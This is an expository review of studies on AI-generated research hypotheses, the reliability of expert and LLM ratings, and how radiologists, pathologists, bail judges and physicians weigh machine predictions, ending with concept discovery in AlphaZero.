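A familiar idea loses only about 0.04 points for being less novel, and gains more than three times as much for seeming easier to test and more likely to be true.

This could be a bias towards one's own ideas, or it could be because the authors had already studied the puzzle and so often had evidence for hypotheses close to their own. They also had the right equipment, data and skills to pursue those hypotheses. A survey of other specialists in the field would help to separate these explanations.

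Senior scientists were less willing to pursue the hypotheses, although they rated them about as novel, feasible and probable as junior scientists did. Willingness was 0.16 points lower on the seven-point scale among the most cited scientists in a field than among the least cited. This effect is small and comes mostly from social science. When Bao and colleagues let the effect vary by field, the estimated difference was 0.51 points in social science, 0.12 in medicine, 0.07 in chemistry and 0.06 in biology. This evidence does not show that senior biologists resist ideas from AI.

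The survey does not show that senior social scientists object to AI in particular, since they may have full research programmes and be just as reluctant to take up a colleague's suggestion. Social scientists also gave the hypotheses the lowest ratings for novelty, feasibility and probability, though the differences between fields were small. Bao and colleagues suspect this is because social scientists disagree more about which theories are right, so a hypothesis that makes sense to one school of thought can seem misguided to another.

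All of these findings concern what people said they would do. Nobody has reported how many of the 5,259 scientists later tested one of the hypotheses.

### Rating the same idea twice

A rating is only useful if the same scientist would give roughly the same one on another day. Zhang, Wang and Chen (2025), in *Scientific judgment drifts over time in AI ideation*, tested this with 63 researchers from six departments at Duke University. Each researcher rated seven ideas in each of two rounds, typically about three weeks apart. Each round included six new ideas from an AI system and one control idea, taken from a recent paper in the researcher's field, which was the same both times. The researchers did not know that any idea would be repeated.

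The reliability of the control idea's overall rating was 0.59, on a scale where 1 would mean that everyone gave the same rating twice. With so few people this figure is itself uncertain, and anything from 0.35 to 0.76 is plausible. The typical error in a single rating was about 1.6 points out of 10. The difference between two ratings contains two such errors, so a change must be larger than

1.96 × √2 × 1.585 ≈ 4.4 points

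before anyone can be 95% confident that a particular researcher's opinion has changed. Few ideas in such studies differ by that much.

The average rating of the control idea rose by 0.44 points, but the rise was not statistically significant (p = 0.12), and the true average change could plausibly be anywhere from a fall of 0.12 to a rise of 1.01. The study mainly shows that expert ratings are noisy, despite its title's reference to drift. It gives no good evidence that ratings moved in a particular direction, and even a clear shift would not have shown that AI caused it, because no group rated the control idea twice without seeing AI ideas. The importance researchers gave to originality, clarity and the other criteria stayed much the same.

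Zhang and colleagues also tried to improve the AI system between rounds by tuning an AI evaluator to match the first set of ratings. The evaluator then chose each person's six ideas for the second round from the same pool of 100. The tuned system's apparent advantage disappeared when they corrected for changes in the ratings of the control idea.

One version of this correction subtracted the change in a person's rating of the control idea from that person's later ratings. A single idea is a very noisy basis for a correction. The average change in its rating has a margin of error of nearly 0.6 points, which could easily hide a real improvement of half a point. Room for improvement was also limited because, on average, nearly three of the six ideas were the same in both rounds. The result gives good reason to distrust gains that developers measure against a single round of ratings, but it doesn't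 show that tuning is useless.

### AI models as judges

Developers often replace the experts with a language model, which can rate thousands of ideas quickly and cheaply. Bao and colleagues compared the ratings of three such judges with those of the authors they surveyed. No judge's ratings of novelty, feasibility or probability had a correlation above 0.35 with the authors' ratings.

Noise in the authors' ratings explains only part of this. If their ratings were about as reliable as those in the Duke study, a judge that knew each author's settled opinion perfectly would still correlate at only about 0.77 (√0.59) with a single rating, and the AI judges were well below that.

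The AI judges' main failing was that they rated almost everything as fairly good, whereas the scientists gave weak ideas very low scores. Telling the judges to use the extremes of the scale barely helped. They also rated AI hypotheses as more novel than the authors' own. DeepSeek R1 gave the AI hypotheses an average novelty score of 7.30 and the authors' hypotheses 6.20, while Gemini 2.5 Flash gave them 6.67 and 4.36, respectively. The survey can't show whether this preference is a mistake, because the authors never rated their own hypotheses.

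The judges did better when they compared two hypotheses directly, picking the one the scientist preferred 53% to 61% of the time, depending on the judge and the quality being judged. Guessing would give 50%. However, their choices changed when the researchers reworded the question without altering its meaning.

Bao and colleagues then trained a smaller model on the scientists' ratings. On new pairs of hypotheses in biology, it predicted the scientist's preference 69% of the time for novelty, 62% for feasibility and 67% for probability. They found that two conference reviewers agree on which of two submissions is better 61% of the time. But the reviewers judged whole papers independently, while the model predicted one person's preferences and had seen that person's own hypotheses. This is a considerable advantage, since scientists tend to like ideas similar to their own. A model trained this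 way could help sort a long list, but it would also reproduce its trainers' preference for familiar ideas.

### Carrying the ideas out

Even a perfectly stable rating might not predict which ideas will work. Two studies at Stanford tested this in language model research, where trying an idea takes weeks rather than years.

For *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?* (2024), Si, Yang and Hashimoto had 49 researchers each write an idea for a new way of prompting language models. A system built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, then a leading model, wrote ideas on the same topics. All the ideas followed the same template, and a language model rewrote them in a uniform style. Then 79 experts, some of whom had also written ideas, reviewed them without knowing which came from AI. They gave the AI ideas an average of 5.64 out of 10 for novelty, against 4.84 for the human ones. The AI ideas scored slightly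 lower on feasibility, but that difference could easily be due to chance.

The researchers did not submit their best ideas. Most thought of one specially for the study, and on average they ranked it near the middle of their past ideas (in the top 43%). To find good ideas, the AI system wrote 4,000 for each topic, of which only about 200 were distinct.

The reviewers barely agreed with each other. When Si and colleagues randomly split them into two groups, the groups agreed on which ideas belonged near the top and bottom 56% of the time, compared with 50% expected by chance. The reviewers' overall scores had a correlation of 0.73 with novelty and only 0.10 with feasibility. Authors in the later survey cared more about probability than novelty when deciding what to pursue themselves. The fields and questions differ, but people may also be more willing to take risks with other people's time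 than with their own.

In the follow-up, *The Ideation–Execution Gap*, Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025) randomly assigned 43 researchers one idea each to carry out; 19 received a human idea and 24 an AI idea. The researchers spent an average of 103 hours on the work, and each wrote a short paper. They could change details such as the dataset but not the central method. New reviewers then scored the finished projects, again without knowing whether the idea came from a human or AI.

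| Average score out of 10 | Human ideas, before | Human ideas, after | AI ideas, before | AI ideas, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 4.91 | 4.90 | 5.78 | 4.73 |
| Excitement | 4.40 | 4.48 | 5.65 | 3.90 |
| Effectiveness | 4.83 | 4.78 | 6.00 | 4.13 |
| Overall | 4.60 | 3.97 | 5.38 | 3.41 |

Scores for the AI ideas fell significantly more than scores for the human ideas on all four measures. The AI ideas finished slightly behind, but the final differences were not statistically significant when each project counted once. When each review counted separately, the differences were significant on every measure except novelty, but four or five reviews of the same project are not independent evidence. The study therefore shows that the AI ideas lost their lead, but it does not establish whether the human ideas were better.

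Part of the fall is probably regression to the mean. The 24 AI ideas had averaged 6.00 for expected effectiveness, compared with about 5.5 for the AI ideas in the original study. Unusually high scores are often partly due to luck, so ideas that receive them tend to score lower when rated again. But this explains at most about half a point of the nearly two-point fall.

Si and colleagues examined two other explanations. The first is that the AI system often proposed expensive tests, such as recruiting native speakers of many languages to judge the results. Reviewers liked these plans, but the researchers had to replace them with automatic scoring in six projects. Leaving out those six didn't change the conclusions. The second explanation, which seems more important, is that the first reviewers had to imagine the results. One wrote that an idea would make a solid paper if the experiments succeeded.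 The later reviewers could see when a method hardly beat a simple alternative or cost too much to run.

For these ideas, the scores before and after the work were only weakly related in most cases. AI ideas rated more exciting beforehand tended to be rated less exciting afterwards. Ratings of untested ideas are therefore fairly good evidence of what experts find attractive but poor evidence of what will work. They remain popular because they cost much less than testing the ideas. A review in the first study cost $25, while paying someone to carry out an idea cost roughly $2,700 plus computing.

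Both studies cover only methods of prompting language models, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet is now very old. Current models may well generate better ideas, but that would not make reviewers better at predicting results. AI agents can now do much of the programming that took up those 103 hours, so in computing, trying an idea may become less work than having a panel rate it.

### Whole fields

If scientists prefer familiar and probable ideas, and AI makes some kinds of research easier than others, their separate choices might narrow a whole field. Hao, Xu and colleagues looked for this narrowing in 41.3 million papers from 1980 to 2025 in biology, medicine, chemistry, physics, materials science and geology (*Artificial Intelligence Tools Expand Scientists' Impact but Contract Science's Focus*, 2024; published in *Nature* in 2026). They used a language model to classify the papers by title and abstract,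 and identified 310,957 (0.75%) that used AI. The model's classifications agreed well with those of human experts.

Hao and colleagues found that scientists who used AI published about three times as many papers a year as those who didn't, and received nearly five times as many citations. Junior scientists who used it went on to lead a project 1.37 years sooner. To measure breadth, the researchers turned the papers into embeddings and calculated how large a region a random batch covered. The region was 4.63% smaller for AI papers, and it was smaller in more than 70% of over 200 subfields. Engagement between scientists was also 22% lower around AI papers.

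The figures on careers are hard to interpret because scientists choose whether to use AI. Those with more money, larger datasets or better students may adopt it sooner and also publish more. Prolific scientists also have more chances to be counted as AI users. If every paper had the same 0.75% chance of using AI, about 7% of scientists with ten papers would have at least one such paper, compared with 20% of those with thirty. Hao and colleagues found that the advantage remained among scientists with similar early careers, so selection is less likely to explain all of it. But this doesn't show that a scientist who starts using AI will publish three times as much.

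The 4.63% narrowing is the difference in topic coverage between papers that use AI and other papers, so it doesn't show that science as a whole has narrowed. AI papers made up less than 1% of the total. They also share a vocabulary, which may bring their embeddings closer together even when their subjects differ. It would help to know whether papers that share another technique, such as electron microscopy, are equally concentrated.

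The best-supported explanation for the clustering is the availability of data. Hao and colleagues found that AI use was concentrated in areas with plenty of data and had almost no relation to a topic's earlier impact or funding priority. The methods that dominate their sample, such as support vector machines and image-recognition networks, need many examples to learn from, which fits this explanation. Most of these methods predict or classify and don't propose hypotheses in words. Preliminary results for language models are similar.

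If data are the reason, an AI system that supplies missing data should have the opposite effect, and some evidence suggests that AlphaFold did. Hill and Stein (2026), in *How Artificial Intelligence Shapes Science*, found that basic research on proteins with no previously known structure rose by 15 to 40% relative to proteins that already had one. AlphaFold had given biologists a starting point for these proteins, which few had studied. Early drug development has not yet shown a similar rise.

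*Does Artificial Intelligence Advance Science?* (2026) reports that research using AI scores higher on two measures of novelty and on citations, though the benefits depend on how scientists use it. These findings are compatible with a narrowing of research, since each paper can combine ideas in a new way while many papers address the same topics.

Scientists who are good at choosing ideas might gain the most from AI, but the study that reported this is unreliable. In late 2024, Aidan Toner-Rodgers, a doctoral student at MIT, reported that an AI tool had led to 44% more new materials in a study of over a thousand scientists at a large company. He also reported that the best scientists gained most because they could tell which of the tool's suggestions were worth testing. Economists and journalists cited the paper widely. In May 2025, MIT said it had no confidence in the data or the research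 and asked the preprint server to remove the paper.

### Null findings in 39 million papers

Bao and colleagues also looked for signs that the models' bias against proposing null hypotheses is affecting the literature. They searched the abstracts of nearly 39 million papers in medicine and social science, published from 2010 to 2025, for statements that something had no effect, relationship or difference. About three quarters of the abstracts had none. This share had been falling, perhaps because of reforms that encourage scientists to publish negative results. After the release of ChatGPT in November 2022, it rose sharply in both fields, more so in medicine, where more papers involve AI.

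This before-and-after comparison can't show that AI was the cause, because no group of papers was unaffected by ChatGPT and other things changed at about the same time, including the mix of subjects scientists studied after the pandemic. The analysis also doesn't identify which scientists used a language model. It shows that medicine has more papers in which AI is a method or a topic, but this was already true before ChatGPT.

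Medical studies often take years, so many papers published in 2023 tested hypotheses that scientists had chosen before ChatGPT existed. If the rise began as soon as ChatGPT was released, AI can't have caused the first part of it by suggesting hypotheses. But AI could still have influenced how scientists wrote up their results, since an abstract reports only some of a study's findings.

Bao and colleagues tested part of this by asking a language model to polish 100,000 abstracts from 2019 without changing their content. The number of null statements stayed the same. However, the abstracts came from the preprint server arXiv. The survey's designers had avoided arXiv because nearly three quarters of its papers are in computing, mathematics and related fields, where researchers rarely test hypotheses in the usual sense. Polishing is also a much smaller intervention than having AI write an abstract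 from results and decide which to mention.

The trend would matter if it were real, because missing nulls make effects look larger than they are. Bao and colleagues illustrate this with a simple model. Suppose a treatment does nothing, so that studies of it give results scattered evenly around zero, and a fraction s of the results below zero never become visible. The average visible result is then

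0.40s / (1 − 0.5s)

in units of a single study's typical error. If 75% of these results are missing, which is the model's assumption for research without AI, a useless treatment appears to have an effect of 0.48. With 85% missing, the assumption for fully automated research, the figure is 0.59. Both percentages are illustrative rather than measured. Even on these assumptions, most of the distortion comes from results that scientists already leave out without any help from AI.

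## How much weight experts give to a machine's finding

When scientists rate an untested hypothesis, there is no known answer to check their ratings against. Doctors and judges who receive a machine's prediction about one patient or defendant are easier to study, because researchers can often find out what the right answer was, and therefore whether the expert gave the prediction too much weight or too little. Experts make both mistakes, sometimes within the same profession.

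### Combining two readings

Bayes' rule gives the amount by which a piece of evidence should change a belief. It is simplest to use with odds, which are the probability that a claim is true divided by the probability that it is false. A probability of 10% is odds of 1/9. The rule is then

new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio

where the likelihood ratio is how many times more common the evidence is when the claim is true than when it is false.

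Suppose a patient has a 10% chance of having pneumonia, which is odds of 1/9. A radiologist sees a shadow on the X-ray that is six times as common in patients with pneumonia as in those without. The odds rise to 1/9 × 6 = 6/9, a probability of 40%. An AI program that flags patients with pneumonia six times as often as other patients then flags the same X-ray. If the two readings are independent, the odds rise to 6/9 × 6 = 4, a probability of 80%.

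The readings are independent only if the AI is as likely to flag patients the radiologist did not flag as those the radiologist did, both among patients with pneumonia and among those without it. If the AI instead responds to exactly the shadow the radiologist saw, its flag was bound to appear and adds no information. The right answer is then still 40%, and a radiologist who says 80% has counted the same shadow twice. Most real cases fall between these two.

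| What the AI's flag adds to the radiologist's reading | Likelihood ratio of the flag, given that reading | Probability of pneumonia |
|---|---|---|
| Entirely new evidence | 6 | 80% |
| Some new evidence | 2 | 57% |
| Nothing new | 1 | 40% |

When an expert and an AI use overlapping evidence, treating the AI's reading as separate can move the expert's estimate in the wrong direction. Suppose the chance of pneumonia starts at 10%, and an AI whose probabilities are usually accurate puts it at 30% after reading an image. That is evidence for pneumonia, with a likelihood ratio of about 3.9. A radiologist who had already reached 60% from the same image would go up to 85% if they treated the AI's reading as separate evidence. But because both estimates come from the same image, the AI's lower one is usually a reason for the radiologist to go below 60%.

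A second reader is most useful when it makes different mistakes from the first. Max Planck Society's *Human–AI collectives make the most accurate medical diagnoses* describes an analysis of over 40,000 diagnoses, in which mixed groups of people and AI models did better than medical professionals or AI systems alone because their errors differed and cancelled out. Doctors may lose some of this benefit if they tell a chat model what they suspect before asking for its opinion. According to *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations* (2026), what a clinician enters can push a model towards either good or bad advice.

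### An experiment with 227 radiologists

*Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2026) tested how well radiologists combine their own judgement with an AI's predictions. The researchers recruited 227 radiologists to read chest X-rays from 324 past patients. The radiologists gave a probability for each abnormality and said whether the patient needed treatment or follow-up. Sometimes they saw only the X-ray, and sometimes they also saw the patient's clinical history, the AI's probabilities or both. The AI was a 2019 image classifier that did not use clinical history. Some radiologists read the same patients with and without its predictions, so the researchers could see how each person's estimates changed.

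Most of these abnormalities have no definitive test, so the researchers used the average opinion of five experienced chest radiologists as the right answer. By this standard, the AI was more accurate than 78% of the participants. A formula that optimally combined the AI's reading with a radiologist's would have been more accurate than 86% of them.

Seeing the AI's predictions did not make the radiologists more accurate on average, although it narrowed the gap between their probabilities and the AI's by about 18%. Seeing the clinical history, which the AI lacked, reduced their errors by 4%.

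The average conceals gains and losses. The predictions helped when they put the chance of an abnormality near zero and did harm when they fell in the middle of the range. They also helped radiologists who had been unsure but harmed those who had been confident that an abnormality was absent. Someone who combined the evidence correctly could not have done worse, on average, for having more of it. Agarwal and colleagues therefore fitted a model of how the radiologists changed their minds:

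log(final odds) = b × log(likelihood ratio of the AI's reading) + d × log(odds from the radiologist's own reading)

A person who combines evidence correctly would give a weight of 1 to both the AI's reading (b) and their own (d), and would use a likelihood ratio that accounts for what they have already seen. The radiologists' estimated weights were 0.26 for the AI's reading and 0.88 for their own. The model also fitted far better under the assumption that they treated the two readings as independent.

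In the pneumonia example, a radiologist with these weights would estimate the probability at about 53%. That is much too low if the AI's flag is entirely new evidence, but too high if it adds nothing.

Double counting can explain the harm, but giving the machine too little weight can't explain it alone, because a person who makes only that mistake still moves in the right direction, just not far enough. For each reading, Agarwal and colleagues calculated how the error would change if the radiologist treated the AI as independent, and compared this with the actual change. They measured error as the gap, in percentage points, between the stated probability and the right answer.

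| Effect of treating the AI as independent | Share of readings | Change in average error when the AI's prediction was shown |
|---|---|---|
| Moves the right way, and not too far | 25.1% | −9.5 points |
| Moves the right way, but possibly too far | 52.4% | +3.2 points |
| Moves the wrong way | 22.5% | +4.2 points |

Weighted by their shares, these changes almost exactly cancel, which explains how advice from a fairly accurate AI could make no difference on average.

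The study's main weakness is that it measured accuracy against radiologists' opinions. If radiologists in general misread some kind of X-ray, an AI that read it correctly would be marked wrong. Agarwal and colleagues got similar results with several other standards, but these also relied on radiologists' opinions. This problem could make the AI look less useful than it was, though it seems unlikely to account for the whole pattern.

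Neither experience nor accuracy without the AI reliably predicted which radiologists would gain from using it. *Revisiting the ABCs of Working with AI* (2026), a reanalysis of the data, found that radiologists who judged their own ability more accurately gained more. This makes sense, because radiologists need to know how reliable their own readings are to decide how much weight to give the AI's.

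### Dividing the cases

Agarwal and colleagues argue that, unless radiologists can learn to combine the evidence better, it is usually best to give a case either to the AI or to a radiologist who doesn't see the AI's prediction. When the AI's probability was near zero, the AI alone did better than radiologists who saw its prediction, and it took none of their time. When the probability was mid-range, radiologists did better without seeing the prediction.

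For one abnormality, the researchers calculated the best way to divide cases among the AI alone, a radiologist alone, and the two together, depending on how heavily a missed diagnosis counted. Even when it counted very heavily, radiologists took part in only 51% of cases, mostly without the AI's prediction. If radiologists had combined the evidence correctly, far more cases would have gone to a radiologist and the AI together.

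This is a strong argument against showing every prediction to every expert, but a weaker one for letting the AI decide alone, because the calculation considers one abnormality at a time and a real X-ray may show several. The calculation also assumes that the AI's probabilities stay accurate for new patients and that radiologists read the remaining cases as they did before, which they might not do if they knew the AI had already removed the easy ones.

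### Pathologists and a fallible cell counter

Radiologists in that experiment underweighted the AI on average, but some may still have made serious errors by following it. Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026), in *Stuck on Suggestions*, looked for such errors among 28 pathology experts, more than half of whom had over 15 years' experience. The experts estimated the percentage of tumour cells in 20 tissue images, then did so again at least two weeks later with an AI's estimate in front of them. In each round, half of the images had a ten-second time limit.

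The AI was very accurate on about half the images and made substantial errors on the rest. The researchers counted an estimate as correct if it fell on the right side of 25%, the share of tumour cells that one DNA sequencing method requires.

The AI's advice reduced the average error from 13.6 to 11.7 percentage points without the time limit and from 15.3 to 12.2 with it. But experts followed the AI from the right side of the threshold to the wrong side in 38 of the 560 assisted estimates (7%), and from the wrong side to the right side in 29.

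The 7% figure is a poor measure of how often experts follow wrong advice, because it is a share of all estimates, including those where the AI was right. It may also include errors that the AI did not cause. An expert who estimates 27% one day might well estimate 23% two weeks later without any advice, and no group repeated the task unaided to show how often this happens.

*Augmentation or erosion?* describes a mammography experiment in which Dratsch and colleagues counted only the cases where the advice was wrong, and found a much larger effect. Twenty-seven radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from a new AI system. The first ten suggestions were correct, which gave the radiologists reason to trust the system. Twelve of the other 40 were wrong.

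| Readers | Correct ratings normally | Correct ratings when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Even very experienced readers got most of these cases wrong. The AI was simulated, and a real system with such a high error rate might lose its users' trust fairly quickly. Still, a short run of correct answers was apparently enough to make specialists accept wrong answers on cases they would otherwise have got right.

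Rosbach and colleagues also measured anchoring. Across all the images, the final estimate was roughly 0.55 times the expert's first estimate plus 0.44 times the AI's. The two weights were 0.57 and 0.41 without the time limit, and 0.50 and 0.48 with it. They interpret the AI's weight as evidence of anchoring, but a weight near a half is not a mistake in itself, because averaging the two estimates is best when the expert and the AI are equally accurate and make unrelated errors.

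Experts gave the AI's estimate a weight of 0.74 when it was closer to the truth than their own first estimate, and still gave it 0.30 when it was further away. They seem to have recognised some of the bad advice without being able to disregard it. The difference probably exaggerates their ability to tell good advice from bad, because the AI tended to be closer when the expert's first estimate was poor. A second look alone would often have moved such an estimate towards the truth, and so towards the AI.

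Time pressure made the experts rely on the AI more, but they gave up 19 correct answers both with and without the time limit. In those cases, their final estimates were further from the truth under time pressure (27.8 points off, against 19.4 without it), but with so few cases and such widely scattered errors, that difference could easily be due to chance.

More experienced experts relied less on the AI. On a scale from 0 (ignoring the AI) to 1 (adopting its estimate), reliance fell by 0.06 with each step up the four experience bands. Experts who were more confident in their unaided estimates also relied on it slightly less, although this result was borderline significant. Those who were more confident in their assisted estimates had relied on it more, perhaps because agreeing with a machine makes people feel surer. Experienced pathologists therefore probably adopt fewer of the AI's errors,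 but also benefit less from its corrections.

### Judges who override a risk score

Experts often justify overriding a machine by saying they have information it lacks. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, tested this claim on 37,855 cases handled by 62 bail judges in a large mid-Atlantic city. For each defendant, the judge received scores from 1 to 6 for the risk of missing court and of being arrested again, with a recommendation to release or detain. The judges overrode about 12% of the recommendations to release and over half of those to detain, or 18% overall.

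It is hard to tell whether the overrides helped, because no one can observe whether a jailed defendant would have missed a court date. Comparing only released defendants would leave out those whom the algorithm would have released but the judges detained. Angelova and colleagues addressed this problem by using the nearly random assignment of cases to judges. Lenient judges release most defendants with a given score, so the outcomes of their cases indicate how defendants detained by stricter judges would have behaved.

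The researchers then compared each judge with an algorithm that released the same share of defendants, because even a judge who is excellent at predicting who is risky will usually see more misconduct if they release more people.

At the same release rates, the judges' decisions led to 2.4 percentage points more misconduct than the algorithm's would have, an increase of about 15%. Ninety per cent of the judges did worse than the algorithm, and the other 10% did better. Nearly 70% of all the judges made overrides that were no better than random.

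The more accurate and less accurate judges overrode the algorithm about equally often, for similar defendants, and used the information behind the risk scores similarly. They differed in how they used information the algorithm lacked. In a survey, the more accurate judges gave more importance to mental health, substance abuse and financial resources, while the less accurate judges gave far more to demographic factors such as race. The less accurate judges also gave too much weight to out-of-state addresses. After somebody on release was arrested for a serious violent offence, these judges detained more low-risk defendants but became no more accurate.

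The more accurate judges had similar years of experience to the others but were much less likely to have worked in law enforcement. These explanations are only suggestive, since 10% of 62 judges is about six people. Rearrest is an imperfect measure of crime because it depends on where police make arrests, but the main result was similar when the researchers counted only missed court dates.

Judges may also follow an algorithm without believing it. In *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, Albright compared bail cases with and without an explicit recommendation and found that lenient recommendations increased lenient decisions by 30–40% in marginal cases. One possible explanation is that a judge might find it easier to defend releasing someone who later commits a crime if the algorithm had recommended release. The weight an expert gives to a machine's finding can therefore depend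 on who will be blamed for a mistake as well as on what the expert thinks is true.

### When a person and an AI do better together

In *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) pooled 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. On average, people working with AI did better than people alone, but worse than whichever did better alone, the people or the AI.

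| Comparison | Hedges' g |
|---|---|
| Person with AI, against person alone | +0.64 |
| Person with AI, against the better of the two alone | −0.23 |
| The same, where the person was better alone | +0.46 |
| The same, where the AI was better alone | −0.54 |
| The same, for choosing between options | −0.27 |
| The same, for creating something open-ended | +0.19 (not significant) |

One set of experiments in the analysis used the same design for different tasks. People spotting fake hotel reviews were right 55% of the time alone and 69% with an AI that was right 73% of the time. People identifying birds were right 81% of the time alone and 90% with an AI that was also right 73% of the time. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at judging when to trust the AI.

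A very accurate machine is hard to improve on partly because its errors are rare. Suppose a machine gets 900 of 1,000 yes-or-no questions right. An expert who reverses some of its answers gains one correct answer for each error they reverse and loses one for each correct answer they reverse, so they do better than the machine only if more than half of their reversals fall on its 100 errors. Random reversals would hit an error one time in ten. If a newer machine gets 980 right, random reversals would hit an error only one time in fifty, but the expert would still need to be right more than half the time.

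The comparison is somewhat biased against the combination, because picking whichever of two measured scores was higher will sometimes pick one that was high by luck. Many experiments also gave people little chance to learn when the AI was wrong. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* reanalysed the same studies and found tentative evidence that combinations did better where participants found out the right answers.

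Nearly all of these experiments predate the widespread use of language models. They are still useful for showing the general pattern, but the effects may be much larger or smaller now.

### Trials with language models

Researchers found a very similar problem in an early trial of a language model. In 2024, they gave 50 doctors written cases to diagnose, and half of the doctors had access to GPT-4. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* gives the median scores as 76% with the model and 74% without, a difference that was not significant. The model alone scored 16 percentage points higher than the doctors without it. Most of what the model could have contributed evidently did not reach the doctors' diagnoses.

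Later trials have been more encouraging. In a 2025 trial, doctors with GPT-4 made better decisions about managing patients but took longer, according to *AI Consilium* (2026). *From Tool to Teammate* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2025) tested having the AI give either the first opinion or the second. Both approaches improved diagnosis compared with conventional resources, *AI Consilium* reports. But doctors with the AI did not clearly outperform the AI alone in either trial.

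The most detailed recent figures come from Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*. Forty-six physicians working in dermatology each answered 16 multiple-choice questions, saw the answer and sources from an AI system called CORA, and could then change their own answer. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. They corrected 110 wrong answers and changed 23 right answers to wrong ones.

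They also failed to adopt CORA's right answers about as often as they abandoned their own. In the 171 cases where only CORA was right, the physician adopted its answer in 110 (64%). In the 48 cases where only the physician was right, the physician kept the right answer in 31 (65%). These counts imply that CORA alone was right about 87.5% of the time, so the physicians would have done even better by accepting all its answers. CORA used Llama 4 Scout, a language model much weaker than current ones, to produce its answers.

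The physicians judged whether each source supported CORA's answer, regardless of what they thought of the answer. These judgements made a large difference.

| | Physician saw support in at least one source | Physician saw no support |
|---|---|---|
| Only CORA was right: physician adopted its answer | 93 of 121 (77%) | 17 of 50 (34%) |
| Only the physician was right: physician kept the answer | 8 of 23 (35%) | 23 of 25 (92%) |

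Paying attention to the sources was reasonable, because answers were right 93% of the time when a majority of physicians saw support for them, compared with 66% otherwise. But the same system had found the sources and written the answers, so a physician who treated a source that seemed to agree as an independent second opinion would be double counting. Physicians who already found an answer convincing may also have been readier to see support for it.

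These were all exercises with written cases. Some evidence comes from practice, though it is harder to interpret. *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology* (Goldsmith-Pinkham, Tan and Zentefis, 2026) followed nearly 400 radiologists as a hospital system introduced an AI that looks for blood clots in the lungs. The radiologists rejected 30% of the clots it flagged at first, but only 12% by the second year.

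The radiologists might have learned that the AI was usually right, or they might have stopped checking so carefully. Either would lower the rejection rate. Mortality did not change, which is reassuring, but a few more missed or wrongly diagnosed clots might not affect it noticeably. When the AI found no clot, the radiologists agreed 97% of the time. That figure would include any cases in which the AI's negative result led them to overlook a clot.

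Some doctors seem to use a language model's output without copying it. In the trial reported in *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, researchers could not distinguish the notes of doctors whose patients had used the chatbot from those of other doctors. This is evidence against wholesale copying, but it doesn't show that the doctors weighed the chatbot's output well, because their notes would look the same if they had ignored it.

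### From one patient to a new hypothesis

Bayes' rule applies to hypotheses as well as to patients, but the likelihood ratio for a hypothesis is often unknown. Researchers can estimate it when a machine makes many proposals of one kind and a laboratory tests enough of them. In the earlier drug-screening example, 1% of all molecules worked, compared with 20% of those at the top of the ranking, so a place at the top multiplied the odds that a molecule worked by about 25. Researchers cannot do this calculation when a system proposes an unfamiliar mechanism and has never proposed anything similar.

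The warning about overlapping evidence probably matters more for hypotheses. A language model has learned from much of the literature a scientist has read, so its agreement with the scientist's hunch may add very little evidence. Google's co-scientist reached the Imperial team's conclusion about phage tails after receiving the team's earlier paper. Agreement between several models is also weaker evidence than it looks, because their hypotheses tend to resemble each other. A scientist can ask whether the machine used anything they hadn't already considered, such as a dataset they had never seen.

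The bail study suggests asking, before rejecting a machine's proposal, what the expert knows that the machine doesn't. A biologist who knows of an unpublished failed experiment has a good reason to override a machine that learned only from published papers, and a much better one than someone who merely finds the proposal odd. Even relevant knowledge doesn't guarantee a good override, since most of the judges had information that the algorithm lacked and still did worse.

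The measured rates of over-reliance and under-reliance don't apply to scientists judging a machine's hypothesis, because a scientist can send a proposal for testing without accepting or rejecting it, as Peltz did. Scientists may also never discover that they were wrong to drop a hypothesis, whereas doctors often find out that they missed a clot.

In the pathology experiment, anchoring moved an estimate along a scale from 0 to 100. A proposed hypothesis might also anchor scientists by affecting which other explanations they think of, but comparing two numbers would not detect that. A better experiment would show half of the scientists a machine's suggestion, ask all of them to list possible explanations for a result, and compare the lists.

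## What experts learn from machines and what skill they lose

Testing experts without the machine, before and after they work with it, can show whether they have learned from it or lost skill, which researchers call deskilling. This comparison assumes that nothing else changed in the meantime, and few studies can establish that.

### Finding a concept inside a chess program

AlphaZero, a Google DeepMind program, became far stronger than any human at chess by playing against itself, without studying human games. In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero* (2025), Schut, Tomašev and colleagues searched the program for ideas that human players lack and tried to teach them to grandmasters.

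In AlphaZero, a neural network estimates who is winning and which moves look promising, and a search uses those estimates to explore continuations and select a move. For each position, the network computes a long list of numbers called activations. A concept vector is a list of weights, one for each activation in a given layer. Multiplying each activation by its weight and adding the results gives a score for how strongly the concept is present in that position. This assumes that the network stores concepts in an additive form. Many known concepts fit that form, but the method would miss any that don't.

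Nobody has to say in advance what the concept is. The researchers take a position and compare the line of play that AlphaZero selected with one that its search explored and rejected. They then look for a vector v that satisfies

v · z⁺(t) ≥ v · z⁻(t) at every move t

where z⁺(t) is the list of activations after t moves of the selected line and z⁻(t) is the same for the rejected line. Many vectors satisfy this, so an optimisation program picks the one whose weights have the smallest total size, which leaves most of them at zero. (In practice the selected line has to score higher by some margin, since a vector of zeros would otherwise satisfy every condition.) If the plan works by avoiding something, such as the loss of a piece, the inequality runs the other way.

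Suppose the network has only three activations. After one move they are (3, 5, 1) on the selected line and (3, 1, 2) on the rejected line. After two moves they are (2, 6, 4) and (4, 3, 2). Only the second activation is higher on the selected line both times, so the optimiser puts all the weight on it.

Most vectors found this way are of little use because they fit only one position or describe something players already know. *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2023, preprint) describes two filters.

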